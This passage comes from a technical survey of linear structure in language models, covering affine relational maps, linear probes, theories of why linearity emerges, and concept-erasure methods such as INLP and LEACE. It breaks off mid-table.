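where the rows of U are the objects' unembedding rows, the rows of V are the classifier's vectors, and c lists its constants. If the rows of U are linearly independent, one solution is

W = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹V and b = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹c

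For example, let the unembedding rows be (2, 0) for "trumpet" and (1, 1) for "guitar", and let the classifier's scores be 2s₁ + 4s₂ + 2 and 3s₂. The solution is

W = [1, 2; −1, 1] and b = (1, −1)

A subject at (1, 1) goes to (4, −1), which the unembedding turns into scores of 8 and 3, the same as the classifier's.

The conversion can fail if the rows are not independent. If the row for "tuba" lay halfway between those for "trumpet" and "guitar", its score would always be the average of theirs, so no output vector could rank the tuba first, even though a classifier could. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 independent rows, so the conversion works for six instruments but can't cover a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

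Other tokens can outscore the correct object even when the objects' rows are independent. If "piano" is added to the example with the row (3, −1), it scores 13 at the output (4, −1) and beats both of the others, because the classifier did not have "piano" among its classes. With more dimensions, it may be possible to fix this by adding to b a large multiple of a vector that gives all the objects the same score and every other token a lower one. Such a vector exists only if the objects' rows, and no others, lie on a common face of the convex hull of all the unembedding rows.

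A token whose row lies inside the convex hull can never rank first, whatever the output vector. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) searched many public language and translation models for such tokens and concluded that most practitioners needn't worry about them. They matter even less here, because faithfulness tests use only answers that the model ranks first.

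### When the final normalisation bends the boundary

Before the unembedding, the model normalises the output vector, which can turn the flat boundary into a curved one. After centring the vector and dividing it by the standard deviation σ of its entries, layer normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Write y for the output after subtracting the mean and applying the gain, and a for the shift. Token t then beats token v when

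(uₜ − uᵥ)·y + σ·(uₜ − uᵥ)·a > 0

The term with y is linear in the map's output, but the other term is not, because σ involves squaring entries and taking a square root. If the shift favours "guitar", the outputs that yield "trumpet" form a cone, and guitarists can lie all around it, in which case no hyperplane separates the two groups.

Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives its formula, which rescales the vector and applies a gain but has no shift. Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change which score is highest, so the boundary stays flat and the argument holds unchanged. For GPT-J, which uses layer normalisation, the argument is an approximation. The *Primer* notes that layer normalisation is affine if σ is treated as a constant, so the approximation is good when σ varies little between subjects.

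### What a classifier leaves open

A classifier over six instruments constrains W only through the five independent differences between their unembedding rows. That fixes 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers out of nearly 17 million, or about one in 800. Infinitely many maps rank the six instruments in the same way but differ in everything else about the output vector. A classifier therefore can't show that Ws + b is close to the model's own final hidden state. Faithfulness can't show this either, since that score depends only on the top token.

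How much of the output a test checks also determines which sense of "linear" it tests. Take a question that the model answers with "yes" or "no". A probe that matches the model's top answer shows that a hyperplane separates the two kinds of input. A probe that matches the probabilities has to satisfy

w·s + b = log(p(yes)/p(no)) = (u_yes − u_no)·o

which is linear decoding of a value, the log-odds. With more answers, matching all the relative probabilities makes every difference (uₜ − uᵥ)·o a linear function of s plus a constant. The part of o that lies in the subspace spanned by these differences is then an affine function of s. Such a probe amounts to an affine relational map in the restricted sense of Marconato and colleagues, so for exact matches within this subspace the implication runs both ways.

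A map built from derivatives differs most visibly from a classifier when it is tested on new objects. The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has 24 countries with 24 different capitals. A classifier trained on eight of those countries has vectors only for their capitals, so it would be wrong about every other country. The LRE, also built from eight countries, matched GPT-J on 88 per cent of the rest. This is possible because a derivative describes how the output responds to changes in every direction, including directions that lead to capitals absent from the examples. The LRE scored 93 per cent on superlatives, with 79 different answers for 80 adjectives, but this is weaker evidence because the map can often succeed by copying the adjective's first token.

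### A trained probe and an LRE on the same questions

The comparison of LREs and trained probes in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* also shows how closely each method matched the model's probabilities. The questions allow 20 answers for a sentence's language, three for its tense, and two each for opinion and truth. Each dataset has between 8,000 and 10,000 sentences, and four fifths of them serve to train the probe. The probe turns a sentence's hidden state into a probability for each allowed answer. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own probabilities,

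Σₜ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the model's probability for answer t and q(t) is the probe's. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely. If the model gives "true" 95 per cent and the probe gives it 60, the top answers agree but the divergence is 0.33.

As a baseline, the paper trained the same kind of probe on shuffled data, in which each sentence's answer came with some other sentence's hidden state. These are the results at a middle layer, with the F1 score for predicting the model's top answer and the KL divergence:

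| Model and question | F1, shuffled | F1, LRE | F1, probe | KL, shuffled | KL, LRE | KL, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tense | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 6.16 | 0.45 | 2.19 |
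| Gemma-2-2B, tense | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, opinion | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, truth | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

In Llama, only the trained probe succeeded on tense, language and opinion. In Gemma, the LRE was slightly better than the probe on truth. The probe's divergence of 0.02 on tense in Llama means that it almost reproduces the model's probabilities. By the algebra above, something very close to an affine map therefore exists on the subspace that distinguishes the three tenses, but the LRE failed to find it.

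The paper also reports results for a support-vector machine trained on Llama's hidden states to predict only the top answer. On tense, its F1 score was 0.94, almost the same as the probe's 0.95, but its divergence from the model's probabilities was 0.76, compared with 0.02 for the probe. Even the probe trained on shuffled data came closer to those probabilities. A support-vector machine isn't trained to produce accurate probabilities, and rescaling its scores might close part of the gap. Still, the example shows that agreement on the top answer implies little about agreement on the whole distribution.

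The comparison between the probe and the LRE is unfair. The probe was trained on thousands of sentences, whereas each LRE was built from five, with a tenth of the data used to choose its settings. For three of Llama's four questions, the best scaling factor β was 5, the largest value tested, so a larger one might have worked better. The exception was truth, the one question on which Llama's LRE did well.

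The LRE's different prompt also changed the answers it had to match. On opinions in Llama, the outputs leaned heavily towards "False" whatever the sentence was, so the LRE's divergence of 0.02 is less impressive than it looks. In Gemma, the outputs on language leaned towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", and the LRE's F1 score against the correct language was 0.01. Gemma's nearly constant answers on opinions under the probe's own prompt pose the same problem. For those opinions, the shuffled baseline had the lowest divergence of the three, so that row is not evidence for or against linearity.

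The result for truth in Llama also held for other pairs of answer words. Newly trained probes still had an F1 score of 0.93 when "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" replaced "true" and "false". Each pair has its own unembedding rows and thus its own subspace, so these are separate successes.

### Concept vectors from inverted maps

An affine map can also yield a classifier by inversion. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from a map for a relation such as "located in the country of". For each object, such as France, they compute

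v = W†(o − b)

where o is the object's vector and W† the low-rank pseudoinverse. They average v over the available examples and scale it to length 1. To classify a city, they pick the country whose v has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state.

This classifier uses the pseudoinverse of W, whereas the one that a faithful map guarantees uses the transpose Wᵀ. The transpose multiplies each input direction of W by its singular value and yields probe vectors, while the pseudoinverse divides by the singular value and yields something closer to representation vectors. Even a perfect map would not ensure that the pseudoinverse's vectors classify well, so whether they do needs to be tested by experiment.

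Chanin and colleagues used 39 of the relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues and estimated each map from 20 examples. In their main version, they took the object's vector from a layer before the last and averaged it over all the object's tokens. They compared the results with linear support-vector machines and with the average of the hidden states for each object. To test edits, they subtracted the old object's vector from the subject's hidden state at every layer and added the new one. They counted an edit as a success if the new object became more probable than the old one. This criterion is easier to meet than that of Hernandez and colleagues, who required the new object to become the top prediction.

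| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B (%) | Edits, Llama 2 7B (%) | Accuracy, GPT-J (%) | Edits, GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map, earlier object layer | 81 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Inverted map, last layer, first token only | 74 | 78 | 78 | 86 |
| Support-vector machine | 73 | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Average of hidden states | 70 | 55 | 73 | 56 |

In Llama 2, the inverted map was significantly more accurate than the support-vector machine in all five random splits of the data. In GPT-J, its advantage is doubtful. When Chanin and colleagues counted every test example equally, the support-vector machine was ahead in two of the five splits, once significantly (p = 0.008). When used to edit the models' answers, the inverted map did better in every split in both models, by 9 to 17 percentage points. Two sets of vectors can thus classify GPT-J's hidden states about equally well but differ clearly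 in how well they change its answers.

The support-vector machines had no constant term, and Chanin and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1. An ordinary linear probe has neither restriction, so it might have been more accurate. The results are good evidence that inverted maps supply useful directions, but not that they beat the best linear classifier.

Classification and editing also worked best at different layers. In Llama 2, classification accuracy improved as the subject's hidden state was taken from later layers, up to layer 19, while edits worked best with vectors from the earliest layers tested, around layer 10. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the early layers have not yet added enough information about the subject for accurate classification.

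They could not explain one of their results. When a single example supplied the map, accuracy was 69 per cent if that example had a different object from the one they wanted to detect, but only 31 per cent if it had the same object. Algebra suggests a reason. With one example, b = o₀ − Ws₀. If the same example also supplies the object's vector, then o₀ − b = Ws₀ and

v = W†Ws₀

If a vector v for France is built from Paris alone, the object's vector cancels out, and v is just a filtered copy of the hidden state for Paris, with whatever else that state contains. If the map comes from a city in China instead, the object's vector doesn't cancel, and v depends on how the output for France differs from the output for China.

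Once inverted, the map can no longer handle new objects, because each object needs at least one example to supply its vector. Chanin and colleagues therefore left out relations in which every subject has its own object, such as countries and their capitals. The original map has its clearest advantage over a classifier on those relations.

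## Why would a nonlinear network contain linear structure?

The design of the output layer explains some of the linear structure, but the rest is only partly explained. A model computes its token scores as a linear function of the last hidden state, so that state must hold some information in linear form. For earlier layers, researchers have proposed explanations based on the training objective, how often the training text mentions a fact, and the convenience of keeping many facts about a subject in one vector. Most proofs cover only the last layer or much simpler networks. No theory yet predicts which features of a large model will be linear.

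### What the last layer guarantees

The log-odds between any two tokens, such as "queen" and "king" in the earlier example, are a linear function of the last hidden state after the final normalisation. This is true of every transformer with a standard output layer, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Training makes the log-odds reflect facts about the world. If a trained model ranks "trumpet" above "guitar" on every prompt about a trumpeter and below it on every prompt about a guitarist, a hyperplane separates the last hidden states of the two groups of prompts.

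The guarantee covers only what the model is about to output. It hardly constrains the middle layers, because later layers can turn a nonlinear code into a linear one. For example, a model of Othello might store along separate axes whose turn it is and whether the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move. The disc's colour is then the XOR of the two, so no hyperplane separates black discs from white. A later MLP could multiply the two values and write the colour along a third axis, which would make colour linearly separable in the last layer but not in the middle one. Lee and colleagues therefore object when papers cite theorems about the last layer to justify linear methods elsewhere, and they list as an open problem why linear structure is clearer in the middle layers.

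*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) looks for a constraint that also applies earlier. An attention head passes information from one position to another by multiplying hidden states by a matrix, which is a linear operation once the attention weights are fixed. If such an operation reads a feature's value correctly in every context, it computes w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is the same vector in every context, so the information it uses always lies in the same subspace.

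The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, which is what we need to explain. A head can also transmit a nonlinear code, for example by copying both Othello coordinates to another position, where an MLP could do the multiplication.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. In some runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a nonlinear output layer allows a nonlinear code but doesn't require it. An ordinary unembedding is itself a linear classifier, so at least one linear classifier must succeed whenever a model with an ordinary unembedding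 does. The experiment illustrates this guarantee for the last layer, but it doesn't explain why the middle layers would contain linear structure.

### What training on the next token favours

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study how training changes the vectors on either side of the softmax. They describe language by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each token stands for exactly one combination, so "queen" is royal and female, and "king" is royal and not female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.

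The model in this theory has one adjustable vector f(d) for each kind of context d and one adjustable vector g(c) for each token c, with no layers. It computes probabilities by applying softmax to the dot products f(d)·g(c). A concept counts as linear if it meets the subspace notion of Park and colleagues, which requires, for example, that g(queen) − g(king) be a positive multiple of g(woman) − g(man).

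The odds of the concepts can produce this result. Suppose the odds of a female word against a male one are the same in every context that leaves gender open, for royals and commoners alike. A model that has learned these odds satisfies

f(d)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f(d)·(g(woman) − g(man))

for all such contexts. The two differences must then be equal, except in directions at right angles to all of these context vectors. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. Real text often violates it, because the odds of a female word are different in a sentence about nurses and a sentence about generals.

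Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the vectors in small steps, can make the differences parallel even when the odds vary. After a context that settles gender as female, male words should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. Let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors for contexts that settle only gender, as female and as male, and let Δ_c be the difference between the female and the male word of pair c. The simplified loss is

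Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c·f₁) + exp(Δ_c·f₀)]

With f₁ and f₀ fixed, learning each Δ_c is the same classification problem with two data points. Gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, as a support-vector machine would. That direction depends on f₁ and f₀ but not on the word pair or its starting point. For example, if f₁ = (2, 1) and f₀ = (−2, 1), every Δ_c turns towards (1, 0) as it grows longer.

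Jiang and colleagues also let training adjust the context vectors, which start with equal length and at right angles to one another. They prove that f₁ − f₀ then turns towards the direction of the word differences. In this limit, the vector used to read gender and the vector used to add it would be parallel.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. The linear structure persisted when training left out some contexts or token combinations. It was weaker but still present when the vectors had fewer dimensions than concepts. Different concepts were nearly at right angles even when they were statistically dependent, which is another reason not to treat orthogonality as a sign of independence.

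Jiang and colleagues also tested a real model, Llama 2 7B. They gave it the same book passages in two languages, averaged the differences between the last hidden states, and compared the resulting direction with the directions for 27 concepts in the unembedding. The direction from French to Spanish passages was closest to those for related token concepts, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

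The argument gives a good reason to expect linear structure next to the softmax in any architecture. It can't explain linear structure in the middle layers, because lookup tables replace all the layers that would have to produce it.

### Where the alignment stops

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask why the directions for a concept seldom become perfectly parallel in trained networks. They consider pictures with two concepts, shape and colour. If s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, the average hidden state for each of the four combinations is

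constant + s·S + c·C + s·c·P

where S, C and P are vectors. The step from circle to square is 2(S + P) among red shapes and 2(S − P) among blue ones. If S and P are at right angles, the cosine between these steps is

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖P‖²/‖S‖²

P is the XOR part of the representation, the same kind of product that made linear probes fail on disc colour in Othello. If P is zero, the steps are exactly parallel.

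For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues derive the alignment at the end of training from the corresponding ratios for the inputs, ν_x, and for the targets, ν_y:

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

The alignment is perfect if either ratio is zero, as when the targets only name the shape and the colour. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, the alignment is 0 in the inputs, 0.6 in the targets and 0.33 in the hidden layer. If we also assume that all layers amplify each part equally, a network with nine hidden layers would reach 0.55 in the last of them. A language model's targets in learning to predict text are single words drawn from many possible ones, so ν_y need not be close to zero and perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

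The alignment can also end lower than it was earlier in training. If the initial weights are very small, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time before it falls. A model that appears to have settled on a linear representation may therefore still be changing.

The theory covers hidden layers as well as the last one. It predicts that when the targets are better aligned than the inputs, alignment rises steadily up to the last layer, but experiments on language models tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers.

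Yang and colleagues also prove that two common kinds of nonlinear function, applied in very wide layers, can weaken a positive alignment but never strengthen it. They tested this in Google's Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from the MLP just before the final hidden state. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. Linear probes did at least as well on new examples for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. On this account, the data and the objective create linear structure, and the network's nonlinear steps erode some of it.

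### All models or none

Researchers keep finding the same linear properties in separately trained models, even though models with different hidden states can make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues ask when a linear property in one model must exist in every other model that makes the same predictions.

Let f(x) be the last hidden state at the end of a text x, and let q be a query such as "plays the". In their definition, a model represents q linearly on a subspace if one matrix A and one vector a satisfy

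P f(s + q) = P(A f(s) + a)

for every text s. Here s + q is the text s followed by the query, and P projects onto the chosen output subspace. Both hidden states come from the last layer. Hernandez and colleagues take the subject's state from a middle layer, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their maps.

Two models have the same next-token distribution if they give every token the same probability after every text. In the simplest case, their hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and both the hidden states and the unembedding differences extend in all of them. Earlier work had shown that a single invertible matrix M then links the models, with f̃(x) = M f(x) for every text. If the first model satisfies f(s + q) = A f(s) + a, then the second satisfies

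f̃(s + q) = (M A M⁻¹) f̃(s) + M a

which is an affine map too. The argument also works in reverse, so either both models have such a map or neither does.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different sizes and to models with unused dimensions. Suppose the hidden states have three coordinates but all the unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate has no effect on any probability, so one model could set it to zero and another to the square of the first coordinate. The theorem therefore requires that the chosen output subspace, and the part of f(s) that the map uses, lie entirely within the components that affect the probabilities. Under these conditions, the linear property holds in all models with that distribution or in none. The same applies to linear probes that predict the model's own answers.

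According to the theorem, a model's next-token probabilities alone determine whether a relation is linear in this sense. The theorem doesn't explain why the probabilities of human text would make a relation linear in all models that share them rather than in none. Marconato and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why linear properties emerge, if they do at all.

The theorem also assumes exactly equal distributions and a shared vocabulary, but separately trained models differ at least slightly in their probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) defines a distance between distributions that, when small, implies similar representations. In the paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other by this measure, and their representations were more similar.

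The theorem guarantees parallel differences only within the components that affect the probabilities, but plots of whole vectors from real models often show them too, so the unused components must be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour models with small unused components. Plain gradient descent may do this because it changes an unembedding row only by adding multiples of hidden states, so it never adds anything outside their span.

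### Facts that the training text repeats

None of these theories explains why a model has an accurate affine map for one relation and a poor one for another. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether the difference depends on how often the training text mentions the facts. They used 24 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and two versions of OLMo, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is public. They counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same stretch of text across the roughly two trillion tokens of that data. For GPT-J, they used an existing index of its training data.

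They then built LREs at eight stages of OLMo's training and measured the causality score of each. They preferred this score to faithfulness because early in training a model may predict the same token for nearly every subject, which makes a useless map look faithful.

The average number of co-occurrences in a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. The average causality score exceeded 90 per cent above a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Smaller models may need more repetition, but three models are too few to establish that. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps, so reaching it is not necessary.

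The threshold stayed about the same throughout training. Most relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens (about 2 per cent of the total) already had good maps. This is evidence against the idea that maps appear only once the model is good at language in general.

Recall alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation occurred together 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in a way that a single affine map doesn't capture.

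The evidence that frequency causes the linear structure is only correlational. The 24 relations differ in many ways besides frequency. For example, countries are mentioned with their capitals more often than companies are with their chief executives, but there are also fewer possible capitals than chief executives. Frequency also improves recall, and by the end of training the causality score was within 11 percentage points of accuracy on average. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often they mention, say, stars with their constellations. Merullo and colleagues did not do this, and Lee and colleagues list the causal question as open.

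The correlation can still be useful without a causal explanation. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, and Merullo and colleagues tried to infer word frequencies from the quality of the maps. They trained a regression on one model, for which they knew the counts, and applied it to the other. The table shows how often its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count, in per cent:

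| Count to estimate | Tested on | Using map quality as well | Using only answer probabilities and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68 | 60 | 67 |

Map quality helped most in estimating how often GPT-J's training data mentioned an object. For co-occurrences in OLMo's training data, the regression was barely more accurate than guessing the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

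### Linear storage with a nonlinear selector

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a purpose that linear structure could serve. It allows a model to keep the answers to many questions about a subject in one vector and to pick out the right one with a small MLP. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer R relations about N subjects if its vectors have

6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects this comes to 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 6 dimensions per relation.

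In the construction, every possible answer has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each of them 1 or −1. A subject's vector lists the codes of its R answers one after another. It is therefore a sum of R vectors, one per answer, each of which is zero outside its own block. One extra coordinate holds the number j of the relation in the question. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and for each block v_ℓ the MLP computes

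ReLU(v_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|) − ReLU(−v_ℓ − 2|j − ℓ|)

and adds up the results. For the block that the question asks about, ℓ equals j, nothing is subtracted, and the expression gives back v_ℓ. For every other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from entries that are at most 1, so both terms are zero.

Suppose relation 1 is instrument and relation 2 is birthplace, and Miles Davis's blocks for them are (1, −1) and (−1, −1). A question with j = 1 returns (1, −1) from the first block and (0, 0) from the second. A question with j = 2 returns (0, 0) from the first block and (−1, −1) from the second.

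The selector has to be nonlinear. A linear function of a subject s and a relation r has the form As + Br, so switching from instruments to birthplaces would change the output by the same vector for every musician, which can't work for arbitrary facts. But once the relation is fixed, the MLP only copies one block to the output, which a matrix can do. Each relation therefore has an exact affine map even though the whole network is nonlinear. A good affine map for "plays the instrument" doesn't rule out a nonlinear mechanism that chooses between instruments and birthplaces.

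Training produced similar solutions in fewer dimensions. In the random-fact experiments described earlier, 128 dimensions were enough to learn 16 relations about 4,096 subjects perfectly. The construction's 16 separate blocks of 72 entries would not fit in 128 dimensions, so the trained vectors must use a more compact code. When the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at random values, the network needed 512 dimensions and had to store the facts in its other weights. Linear maps then recovered nothing from the subjects' vectors. Learned vectors still take up storage, because the model needs a separate one for each of the 4,096 subjects.

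The structure also appeared with far less repetition than the thresholds in OLMo and GPT-J would suggest. With 16 relations, each fact appeared in training at most about 234 times on average. The comparison is loose because these small networks had nothing else to learn, but a thousand repetitions can't be a general requirement for linear structure.

To test the selector, Ravfogel and colleagues used a relation's fitted linear map to compute the smallest change that should swap one answer for another. The network usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others. In a harder test, they drew new random facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors using the old maps. They left the rest of the network frozen, and it answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly, whereas a network trained with frozen random vectors stayed near chance.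 This is better evidence for linear storage than a successful probe, because the network could use sums it had never encountered in training.

Storing every answer in the subject's vector becomes impractical for questions with several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" With 16 relations, there are 256 possible two-step questions about each subject and 65,536 four-step ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model answering such questions directly needs either very large vectors or many other weights. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it can look up that person's vector next, so each vector needs to store only the answers to one-step questions. In their experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks that wrote out the steps were almost always right, including with four steps and 16 relations. Accuracy fell sharply for networks that answered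 directly.

For pretrained language models, the evidence is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for each relation in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the averages ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. For people, the score before the first layer was only 0.44, so the early layers apparently add much of the information that the small networks keep in their token vectors. The account fits the earlier finding that a musician's vector includes the instrument even when the prompt doesn't mention instruments. But Ravfogel and colleagues tested the selector by intervention only in their small networks. In the pretrained models, they showed that linear probes can recover many answers,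 which doesn't establish that the models store the answers as a sum or use such a selector to choose among them.

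## Does the model use what these tools find?

A probe or an affine map can show that a hidden state contains some information in linear form, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers erase a property that a hyperplane separates, move the hidden state along a direction, or invert an affine map to swap one object for another, and then check whether the output changes. Any of these edits can affect more than its target, so these tests need controls just as much as probing experiments do.

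### Information that a task can't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on a network trained on this data still recognised the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe on a network trained on the same number of sentences of mixed tense reached 82.9 per cent.

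Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from another model. When they started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent for both networks. In an artificial task, they trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the answer. Larger networks retained more of this information.

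These networks predated transformers and the probes had a hidden layer, so the numbers don't carry over to linear probes on a modern language model. But unused information can remain in a transformer for an additional reason. The layers only add to the hidden state, so whatever an early layer writes there persists unless a later layer cancels it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states to test whether the model uses them. BERT predicts words from the context on both sides. If it relies on parts of speech to do this, its predictions should get worse without them. To remove a property, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the hidden states onto the subspace at right angles to the classifier's vectors,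 and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's word predictions were 94 per cent accurate before any removal, because in this experiment the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Linear probe (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
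|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can succeed without establishing that the model uses the information at the probed layer.

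The large drops are harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical roles. Removing that many dimensions at random did almost as much damage, so most of the damage might have nothing to do with grammar.

### Why a probe's direction is the wrong one to remove

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on correlated features even when it doesn't need them. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for a person's gender and one for their profession. Four people are at these points:

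- a woman who is a surgeon, at (1, 1)
- a woman who is a teacher, at (3, −1)
- a man who is a teacher, at (−1, −1)
- a man who is a surgeon, at (−3, 1)

The sign of the first coordinate always gives the gender. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has a margin of 1, set by the two people closest to the boundary, the woman surgeon and the man teacher. For these two, profession happens to coincide with gender. The vector (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally, also classifies everyone correctly and has a margin of 1.41. A support-vector machine maximizes the margin, so it produces (1, 1), although profession adds nothing to its accuracy.

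Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the other features separate the classes among the examples nearest to the boundary. Logistic probes do the same if the data are separable and training runs long enough. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes some information about profession along with some about gender. In experiments on four datasets, INLP harmed main-task performance more as the concept and the task became more correlated. Even when a classifier had not used the concept, INLP either made it less accurate or made it start using the concept. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that the model had relied on the property.

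### Linear concept erasure

An eraser called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids much of this damage. It is based on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023), who showed in *LEACE* that linear predictors of a class do no better than the best constant prediction if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the prediction, such as the logistic loss.

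One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Let m be the mean of a class with label z. For any w and b,

average over the class of loss(w·h + b, z) ≥ loss(w·m + b, z)

If every class has the same mean m, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always returns w·m + b, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant one. Conversely, if two class means differ, giving a constant predictor a small weight in the direction of the difference reduces the logistic loss.

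Equal means also rule out linear separability, since the common mean lies in the convex hull of every class. A linear classifier can still beat chance, because accuracy is not a convex loss. If one class has points at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the other has points at 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly. A nonlinear probe may recover the class perfectly, as in the XOR pattern, where both classes have their mean at the centre of the square.

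Among all affine functions that make the means equal, LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least on average. For two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. LEACE reads the class with the vector Σ⁻¹δ but subtracts along δ. It thus keeps apart the two roles that probe vectors and representation vectors play, whereas INLP uses the probe's vector for both. The example with four people shows the difference:

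| Person | Original | One step of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
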